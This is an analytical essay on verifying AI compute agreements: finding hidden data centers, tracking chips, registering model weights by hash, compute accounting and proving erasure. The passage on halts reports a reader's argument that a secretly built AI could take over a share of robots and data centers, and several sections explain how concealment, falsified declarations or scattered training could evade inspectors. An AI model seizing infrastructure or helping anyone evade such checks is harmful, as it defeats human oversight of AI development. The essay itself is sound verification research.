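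Cooling is the main clue for a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters, but it must shed 10 megawatts of heat. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. That 3% is still a lot of buildings, since the country has millions, but a data center's towers would stand on the ground in tall rows, unlike the smaller units on some commercial roofs.

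This equipment is economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would more likely use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad. Many other businesses have them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Power draw is less distinctive than cooling, even for fairly large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Paper mills, chemical plants and large university campuses can also have steady loads of this size, and so can cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. At 1 megawatt, inspectors would also have to consider cold-storage warehouses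 and telephone exchanges.

The 10-megawatt mark is a limit on power, so a site below it can hold more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. In Epoch AI's survey, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or roughly 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site with similar chips could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents and stay just under the mark.

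Concealment can let larger sites escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They have little evidence on how effective concealment can be and describe the uncertainty as large.

They also suggest a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden site. They expect that investigators could trace most of the world's chips to an owner, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, so no hidden site could be larger than that. This limit is loose, since Colossus 2, the largest data center by computing capacity in Epoch AI's survey, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The limit also assumes that no known owner has an undeclared site.

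### The test behind the 10-megawatt mark

Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts on a single test from 2025. Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that tries to recognize data centers in images, found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). At least one of these was a small university cluster.

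The classifier's failure to find any of the four small sites is weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The classifier's perfect score on larger sites also doesn't show that it would find every such site. If the sample had contained 20 larger sites, for example, a classifier that misses 14% of them on average would have had about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰).

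The largest site the classifier missed in the test was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The classifier's detection limit could therefore be anywhere in that range, not necessarily 10 megawatts.

A search also needs a low rate of false alarms. If a country had 2 million commercial buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 2,000 buildings, even if the classifier found every real data center.

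Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt mark depends on one analysis, but they argue that the test is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Some larger sites may be harder to recognize than the test suggests. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor cooling fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which would probably put it above 10 megawatts. It expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

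### What Epoch AI's survey has found

Epoch AI's survey better shows what a long public search can achieve. The latest edition covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, these held 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The edition that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15%.

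The researchers find candidates in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then look for them in satellite images and permit documents. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of cleared land. They recognized the site because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Some discoveries were accidental, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they found while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

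#### From cooling units to chips

To estimate a site's computing power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips from the power and from what it knows about which chips the owner was buying at the time.

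Images of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The agreement isn't always this close. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. It now expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

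Power estimates based on cooling equipment are accurate enough to show that a large undeclared site exists, but not to check a declaration closely. If a firm declares chips that would use 100 megawatts and the cooling equipment suggests 130, the difference is within the normal error. But those 30 megawatts could also power about 37,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, at the same ratio of chips to power as in Abilene.

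#### What the 46% means

The 46% figure doesn't measure Epoch AI's chance of finding a hidden data center. The survey prioritizes the largest sites, includes few that opened before 2024, and covers mostly American ones. Most of the remaining computing capacity is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't cataloged. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of capacity.

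The survey's coverage roughly tripled in about a year, while the world's stock of chips also grew quickly. The earlier figure of 15% therefore reflects how much work Epoch AI had done more than how many sites could be found. But many owners had announced their projects or published their plans, and a search for a site its owner wanted to hide could not rely on such disclosures.

### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

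Researchers disagree about how much a verifier should rely on finding undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail if regulators decide that smaller amounts of computing capacity are dangerous. Smaller sites are harder to find, but tracking a new chip from the factory to a small site isn't much harder than tracking it to a large one. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search only once, for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

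Scher and colleagues also give chip tracking a central role, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips from only a few makers. They rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100 or below. They rate electricity monitoring as no help even at 1,000. They rate supply chain tracking as very useful to international inspectors at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's threshold, but only somewhat useful at 100 and below to governments searching their own territory.

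These ratings are judgments, and the same appendix suggests small clusters would take a long time to find. It gives governments two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, although the draft treaty requires them to find every covered cluster within 120 days.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, combines both approaches in Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in data centers too large to hide easily, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 600,000, enough for six sites of 100,000 each. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the group's members had different intuitions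 about secret projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

Chip tracking is most convincing for chips that haven't been made yet. Records of existing chips may not show where all of them are. Megaspeed's import records, for example, showed 136,000 GPUs but not where 50,000 of them had gone. Sales records for smuggled chips may lead only to a reseller, so finding the chips would take images, electricity records or a person who knows where they are. These methods work best when the chips are at one large site, so smuggled chips spread over small sites would be the hardest to find.

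### Training spread over many small sites

The case for searching for large buildings assumes that training a powerful model requires one. Clark (2025) argues in his newsletter that distributed training, which splits the work between distant data centers, removes this requirement. A site with 16 H100s would use only about 20 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image or an electricity bill.

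MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem. The draft treaty already prohibited people from linking small sites to train a model together, but an owner whose site was below the registration threshold could deny that it was part of a network. MIRI's researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales. This work led to the treaty's memory limit, which reduces the number of chips that an unregistered site can hold. The simulation results suggest that secretly training a leading model under the limit would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

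MIRI argues that inspectors would still catch an operation like this, for three reasons. Governments would already have located most existing chips, leaving few for a secret network. The network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, some of whom might report it. If inspectors found one site, evidence there might lead them to the others.

The argument about staff is probably the strongest, since so many sites would need a lot of visits. But a technician who looks after a few small sites might not know that they belong to a network. The argument about existing chips is weaker, because 20,000 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each would need 320,000, about half of the 600,000 that could remain unlocated under Plan A. MIRI's conclusions also depend on a simulation of training at scales that nobody has tried, and its post summarizes a report that it had not yet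 published.

The largest successful distributed training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and even that run used AI chips. The same article cites an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble a network that large in secret, but tens of thousands of sites with AI chips would be a much smaller undertaking.

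### What it means when a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence that no hidden site exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden data center, and that a search would have an 80% chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the inspector's estimate should fall from 20% to about 5%.

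Imagine 100 countries in this position. Twenty have a hidden site, and the search finds 16 of them. It finds nothing in the other 84 countries, of which 80 have no hidden site and 4 do. The chance that a country still has a hidden site after a search that found nothing is therefore:

4 ÷ 84 ≈ 4.8%

In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden site before the search and *s* is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that remains is:

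p × (1 − s) ÷ (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

The starting estimate matters a lot. A rival government that initially put the probability at 50% would still put it at 17% after the same search. Two governments could therefore agree on how good the search was and still disagree about whether to trust the result.

The answer also depends on the size of the site the inspector is looking for. The chances of finding a site in the table are illustrative, and each case assumes the inspector initially sees a 20% chance that an undeclared site exists.

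| Size of hidden site in H100-equivalents | Chance of finding it | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18.4% |

Finding nothing barely changes the inspector's estimate of whether a hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents exists. A report that "the search found no hidden data centers" would be true in all three cases, so it also needs to include the size of site the search could have found.

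Inspectors also have to consider which data centers a detection rate was measured on. A method that finds 80% of openly run data centers may find far fewer hidden ones. If concealment cut the rate to 40%, a search that found nothing would leave a 13% chance that an undeclared data center exists.

#### Why the methods don't simply multiply

Using several methods should help. If satellite images and aerial photographs each had an 80% chance of revealing a hidden site, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If neither revealed a site, the inspector's estimate of the chance that one exists would fall from 20% to about 1%.

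But the failures are related, because both methods depend on the outside of the building looking unusual. In the worst case, aerial photographs would miss exactly the same sites as satellite images, and the second search would leave the suspicion at 4.8%. More realistically, suppose that 10% of hidden sites look completely ordinary from outside and that both methods can find some of the others. However many more pictures the inspector collects, the suspicion can't fall below about 2.4%:

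0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Visual detection and power monitoring can also fail together, though the connection is less obvious. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site too small to stand out in the electricity company's records is also likely to have ordinary cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent because a data center that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill, which is true for a large site. Baker and colleagues describe their six approaches as largely independent, but a small, loyal staff would weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews.

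An inspector looking for the 2,000 chips in the rented hall would therefore gain little from adding aerial photographs to satellite images. Sales records would help more, because whether they include the chips depends little on how the hall looks. If the chips came through a reseller under another company's name, the inspector's best source might be someone who had worked in the hall.

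## How much hidden compute would matter

No mix of sales records, inspections and satellite searches will find every chip. Anyone designing a verification scheme therefore has to decide how many undeclared chips would defeat its purpose, and assess whether inspectors could detect that many.

### The nuclear "significant quantity"

Nuclear inspectors work to a fixed figure called a significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready to use and has not been in a reactor, inspectors aim to detect its loss within about a month, because turning it into a weapon might take only weeks.

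Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how many items to check. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Four missing cans would make a significant quantity. By the sampling formula used earlier for chips, inspectors would need to check about 527 cans for a 95% chance of detecting that any of those four are missing.

Eight kilograms is the amount inspectors are trying to detect, though a bomb can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs even less.

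AI has no agreed equivalent, partly because the computing needed to train a dangerous model depends on training methods, which improve every year, while the physics of plutonium stays the same. A smaller number of chips can also do the same work by running longer, since 1,000 chips running for 100 days do as much arithmetic as 10,000 running for 10. And governments may want to prevent different things, from training a superintelligence to running a stolen model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists how certain a verifier must be as one of the political choices in AI verification, which seems right, since engineers can't answer it alone.

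### Plan A's estimate

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is probably the most detailed public attempt to work out what a hidden stock of chips could achieve. In it, the United States and China stop AI software from improving just short of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress gets faster and faster. They keep building chips, but only for data centers that both can monitor.

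The earlier figure of 98.5% of chips located comes from Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, which says that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The scenario's pause starts in about 2030, and humans hand some powers of government to AI in about 2040, so a decade is barely long enough. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal before the decade is up.

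The 1.5% looks like the pessimistic end of the group's estimate. A passage from the plan's analysis of covert projects, quoted in online discussion, gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity. This is the share China would get without the United States finding unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the time of the discussion. In one branch of the scenario, however, the group assumes only about 500,000, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

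| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the scenario's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| As Astral Codex Ten reports it | 3 million | 1.5% |

The figures are therefore compatible, but the largest is six times the smallest. A more important ambiguity is that Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and then to China's chips alone. If China has a tenth of the world's capacity, 1.5% of its own chips is 0.15% of the world's, or 300,000 of the 200 million. To hide 1.5% of the world's capacity, China would have to hide 15% of its own, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

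The size of the hidden stock affects how reliable the decade estimate is. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 has a two-hundredth as much computing capacity for research. If progress were proportional to capacity, the project would take 200 years to repeat one year of declared research. If progress rose only with the square root of capacity, it would take 14 years, and a project with 3 million would take 6. The square root is an illustration, not part of the group's model, but any such model must assume some relationship between capacity and progress, and nobody has measured that relationship at this scale.

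The group's optimism also depends on when the deal begins. It worries much more about covert projects if AI is already doing most AI research by then, because the hidden chips would run far better software from the start.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, give a similar figure of about 99%, but for the share of AI computing capacity in data centers large enough to declare. The share inspectors know about could be higher, because they might trace some of the other 1% through sales records, or lower, because a government might leave a large data center off its list.

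### The same share of today's chips

The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 303,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% of full speed, in 100 days (8,640,000 seconds) they would do:

303,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, a fiftieth as much. Epoch AI's largest training estimate published in 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and the hidden chips could match that in seven weeks. Developers now disclose little about their training, so the largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger than any published estimate. A developer also uses a lot of compute on experiments before the final run, and a hidden project would have to do the same or copy somebody else's results.

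This calculation may understate what the chips could do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly three times as much per chip as in this calculation, possibly because the paper assumes faster, less precise arithmetic. At that rate, the 303,000 chips would do 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. The world's stock has also probably doubled since 2025, which would double both results.

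Stocks of this size have already gone missing from sales records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, which is more than twice the 303,000 and roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centers, where a cooperative government could declare them and inspectors could count them. Even so, smuggling on this scale suggests that Plan A's reliance on customer records is risky.

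Whether 303,000 hidden chips would matter depends on what the scheme is for. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to do various amounts of training in 100 days, under the same assumptions as above.

| Amount of training | FLOP | H100s needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.0014% |
| EU notification threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.014% |
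| New York's threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 0.14% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 0.7% |

A register that was 98.5% complete might be good enough for Plan A, where hidden chips would compete with a vast declared stock. It would give poor assurance under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, because the 303,000 hidden chips could exceed its training limit in under two and a half hours.

All of these amounts are far below the gap of 1.3 million that a comparison of the register with world production could reliably detect. A satellite search might find the larger amounts if they were kept at a single site, but not 290 chips.

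Running a model takes fewer chips than training one. The trillion-weight model from the first section takes up two terabytes, so it would fit in the memory of 25 H100s. If a scheme is meant to stop anyone from running a stolen copy, it can miss at most a few servers.

### How better algorithms shrink the tolerable remainder

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. A hidden stock of 2,000 chips would be too small for the task today, but in two years it would be nearly twice as large as necessary, even if its owner never added a chip.

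Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate, but the range is wide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The last column of the table shows when 16 chips, the number at which registration starts under the MIRI draft treaty, would be enough.

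| Computing needed | Chips after 2 years | Chips after 5 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3,050 | 510 | 10.8 |
| Halves every 8 months | 1,250 | 55 | 6.2 |
| Falls threefold a year | 1,110 | 41 | 5.9 |
| Falls fourfold a year | 625 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Halves every 5 months | 360 | 2 | 3.9 |

The later columns are extrapolations, and there must be some limit to how few chips a task can need. Still, the downward trend is a problem for any fixed threshold. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

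Plan A tries to delay this by getting most of its progress from more chips and as little as possible from better algorithms, on the grounds that ideas can leak to a hidden project and declared chips can't. It would also make laboratories publish their methods, which should discourage companies from paying for research that their rivals can copy. But a hidden project can use the published methods too. One critic, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that a slowdown should not require publication at all, because most AI advances came from researchers freely sharing their findings.

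Another participant in the same discussion doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If they halved its pace, the fall from 10,000 chips to 41 would take ten years instead of five, which is about as long as Plan A lasts.

A single discovery could also improve efficiency as much as many small advances. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as an H100, so a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would in principle have the raw capacity of 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to write software as efficient as the brain. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks whether the plan's model allows for a hidden project that rushes to develop a brain-like design. The reply is that huge jumps in efficiency have rarely come from work using far less compute than the leading projects have. That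 is reasonable evidence that a hidden project won't make such a jump in any given year, but weaker evidence that it won't over a decade in which it has little else to work on.

### What a hidden project would lack

A hidden project can't openly recruit staff, buy specialized training data or send a broken chip back to the manufacturer. Two readers of the plan disagree about how much the shortage of data matters. One expects high-quality data to become a tighter limit than computing power between 2028 and 2030. The other points out that models already learn a lot from tasks whose answers a computer can check, which a hidden project could generate itself.

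Chip failures would probably hinder a hidden project less than a participant in the discussion suggested. The participant said that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would ruin a project that couldn't replace them. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year cited earlier, about 478,000 of 500,000 hidden chips would still work after ten years. Older chips may fail faster, but verifiers couldn't count on failures to end a hidden project.

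A hidden stock's shrinking share of the world's computing capacity is a more serious handicap. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the growth in total capacity under the plan at about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock that began as 0.25% of the world's capacity would fall to 0.0025% in 2033 and 0.000025% in 2040. A hidden project could hardly overtake declared projects with so much more capacity. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its scenario a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win.

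This defense works against a rival that wants to get ahead. It is much less useful against a hidden project that builds a model that can help design a biological weapon, because such a model would be dangerous even if the declared ones were far better.

The growing stock of declared chips is also a risk. Forethought argues that if the deal broke down, those chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. By then, the hidden chips might be the smaller problem. If the world's stock had grown 100-fold from 200 million H100-equivalents, a government that seized 1% of it would have 200 million, 400 times the 500,000 it had hidden.

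### When the declared chips are switched off

A halt stops AI development on declared chips, so it no longer stays ahead of development on hidden ones. The AI Futures Project outlines a halt as an alternative called Plan S, and a reader proposed a stricter version in which governments destroy a large share of existing chips along with the factories that make them. A member of the group replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't gain much strategic advantage under Plan A but might under Plan S. He imagined negotiations over restarting AI development dragging on until 2040, by which time the covert project has improved its algorithms 10- to 100-fold and is a few years from automating AI research.

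That scenario doesn't require unusually fast progress. A 100-fold improvement over ten years is about 1.6-fold a year, well below the threefold rate above, and would let 100,000 chips do work that initially takes 10 million. Nobody else would be advancing, because every declared chip would have been shut down or destroyed.

The reader who proposed dismantling the factories thought there was a better than 70% chance that spies would find such a project. He thought countries that had just destroyed their own chip industries would probably bomb it. He also argued that Plan A is more vulnerable than a halt. Under Plan A, the world would be full of robots and enormous data centers, and a secretly built AI could try to take over a few percent of them. After a halt, it would have to build its own industry first, and other countries would probably notice. The group's member said the group's model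 didn't make the answer obvious either way.

The two sides mostly disagree about what a hidden AI could do once it existed. If it could gain a decisive advantage with only the chips it was trained on, a halt would need a far more complete register than Plan A does. If it needed factories, robots and more chips, inspectors under a halt would have another chance to find what the register missed.

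## Registering and surrendering model weights

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if its developer stores each weight in one byte. That fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a 400-gigabit network link, common in data centers, could transfer it in 20 seconds.

No factory makes the copies, so inspectors have no production record to limit how many could exist.

Ordinary use creates many copies of a model's weights. A model with one terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a firm would probably use two servers of eight. If it runs the model this way on 10,000 H100s, it has 625 working copies, plus backups and the checkpoints (intermediate versions) it saved during training. The number of copies changes whenever somebody restarts a server, so a practical register lists models rather than copies, and it can be complete even if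 nobody knows how many copies exist.

Whistleblowers are also less likely to help, because one person can copy a file. If only two people know about the copy, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that no one reports it is 98%, compared with 13% in the earlier example of a data center with 200 staff.

### Identifying a file by its hash

A register can identify a model by its hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same hash. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

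A firm can register a hash of a model's weights without revealing them, because nobody can work out a terabyte of weights from 256 bits. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, suggests that an agreement might require developers to register hashes of every checkpoint and the training data behind it. Suppose a firm registers hashes of 40 checkpoints during a training run in March, and in September an inspector asks for the seventeenth. If the file's hash matches the one registered for that checkpoint, the firm had exactly that file in March.

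Any change to the weights, even a harmless one, changes the hash, so it no longer matches the registered one. For example, developers often round a finished model's weights from two bytes each to one so that it runs on fewer chips. They may also fine-tune a model, which means briefly training it further for a particular job. The firm could register each version, along with the steps that produced it from a listed one. An inspector could then repeat those steps and check whether they produce the same hash, provided the steps give exactly the same result every time.

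Hashing every file on the register tests only whether the register's entries are correct. To look for unlisted models, the inspector has to hash the large files on a random sample of servers and search the register for each hash. Most unmatched files would be harmless, such as customers' data, and the inspector would need another way to tell what was in them. Sampling servers would also miss weights stored elsewhere, such as on a drive in somebody's desk.

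### Testing whether two models are related

An inspector who finds an unlisted model can check whether it comes from a listed one by comparing the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the new version stays closely correlated with the original, while models trained separately from random starting points have almost no correlation. This comparison requires both weight files. The inspector can also give both models the same prompts and compare their answers, which works even if a model can be reached only over the internet.

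Users noticed such a resemblance in January 2024, when somebody anonymously posted a compressed model online that gave very similar answers to a model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model. The compressed file's hash would not have matched that of the uncompressed original.

Similarity tests give a score, so the inspector has to choose a cutoff above which two models count as related. If unrelated pairs score above the cutoff 1% of the time, comparing one suspicious model with 2,000 registered ones would produce about 20 false matches. Two models may also give similar answers because they were trained on much the same data, or because one was trained on the other's answers. Comparing weights avoids most of these false matches, since training on a model's answers doesn't copy its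 weights.

A similarity cutoff could also shorten the register. If a firm has 300 fine-tuned versions of one model, the rules could let it make a single entry for all versions above the cutoff. But the inspector can compare only models that somebody has found.

### Compute accounting

Unlike copying a file, training a large model uses a lot of chip time, which leaves evidence. Compute accounting checks whether the declared uses of a set of chips add up to the work those chips could have done, so it can reveal that somebody has trained an unlisted model.

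*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early system of this kind. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

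To see how the accounts work, suppose a firm has 10,000 H100s and runs them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of full speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the firm's declared training runs and other jobs explain 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rest is unexplained:

3.1 × 10²⁵ − 2.5 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 17 days of computation for the whole cluster. It is below the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but six times the training limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

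The 40% is an assumption, so the firm may have done nothing wrong. If its chips averaged 32%, they did about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and nothing is missing. If they averaged 50%, they did 3.9 × 10²⁵, and the unexplained part grows to 1.4 × 10²⁵, enough to train a model above the EU threshold.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high speed, so that a firm can't gain hidden computing by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But an honest, inefficient firm that averaged 32% would seem to be hiding more than a third of its work if the inspector assumed 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest using a speed that firms can achieve in practice, and giving firms technical help to reach it. They note that developers commonly achieve around 50% in training.

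Inspectors can also meter electricity, because chips that draw more power than their declared jobs need may be running undeclared ones. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip would be more precise but might require changing the server design. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

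Developers often have chips repeat some calculations during training to save memory. These repetitions use power without adding to the training total, so a firm could claim that they used electricity that actually went to an undeclared job. The rules might therefore have to limit how much repetition a firm can claim.

#### Checking that the declared work is real

A firm could close the gap on paper by declaring work that its chips never did. Inspectors can test for this by repeating randomly chosen parts of a declared training run. They start from a saved checkpoint, train on the declared data and check whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint.

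Suppose the 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared work consists of 1,000 equal segments, of which 200 are false. By the sampling formula used for chips, inspectors would need to repeat about 14 segments for a 95% chance of choosing at least one false one, which would take 1,000 H100s about 10 days. If only 10 segments were false, inspectors would need to repeat about 259, which would take the same chips six months. Those 10 segments could still conceal 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of other work, 25 times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires approval.

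These numbers hold only if a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a firm might be able to fake the results of training it never did, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Both the firm and the inspector must also trust the computers that repeat the work, because the inspector needs an accurate result and the firm doesn't want its model stolen. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. Non-AI work on AI chips, such as scientific simulations, would need its own tests or have to move to other chips.

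Cankaya expects that checking totals will not be enough to catch a government determined to cheat, and wants evidence that identifies each job. Totals would do little to enforce a ban on certain uses of a model, for example, because a banned use may take no more computing than a permitted one.

#### What balanced accounts can miss

If the accounts balance, the inspector knows that those chips did not have enough unaccounted-for time to train a large unlisted model during the 90 days. But a stored model uses no chip time, so a firm that trained two models last year and registered only one could still produce this year's accounts without a discrepancy.

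The accounts also leave out chips that are not on the register. The 2,000 chips in the rented hall could do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of full speed, which is as much as the unexplained work in the example. The firm's accounts for its declared chips would still balance.

A firm might also declare a secret training run as other work, such as answering customers' questions. Repeating a sample of the declared work could expose this, but only if the secret run was large enough to affect the sample. Small jobs can fall within the margin of error. A 1% error in the firm's total is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs, so somebody who had stolen a model could adapt it without creating a noticeable gap.

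### Proving that a device has been wiped

If a model's owner surrenders it, the authority will want evidence that the owner's computers no longer hold the weights. One technique is a proof of secure erasure, which *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines as an exchange in which a verifier seeks evidence that a device erased its memory during the exchange.

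The verifier has the device fill its entire memory with random-looking data, then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations. A device that still holds the weights has no room for some of that data, so it can't return all of it. Suppose a server has 15 terabytes of storage and its owner has secretly kept a one-terabyte model. One-fifteenth of the data is missing, so if the verifier checks 44 locations, it has a 95% chance of requesting some of the missing data. Checking 1,000 locations would give it the same chance of detecting as little as 45 gigabytes.

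The device has to answer before it could compute the missing data or fetch it from another machine. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments for the engineering company Amodo Design that used a method from Bursuc and colleagues. The device generates the data itself, with each piece depending on many earlier ones. In a test on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the main processor could do about 40,900 steps of this calculation in a millisecond, the time allowed for an answer. Recomputing a missing piece would take at least 65,536 steps, so a device that had to do this would answer too late.

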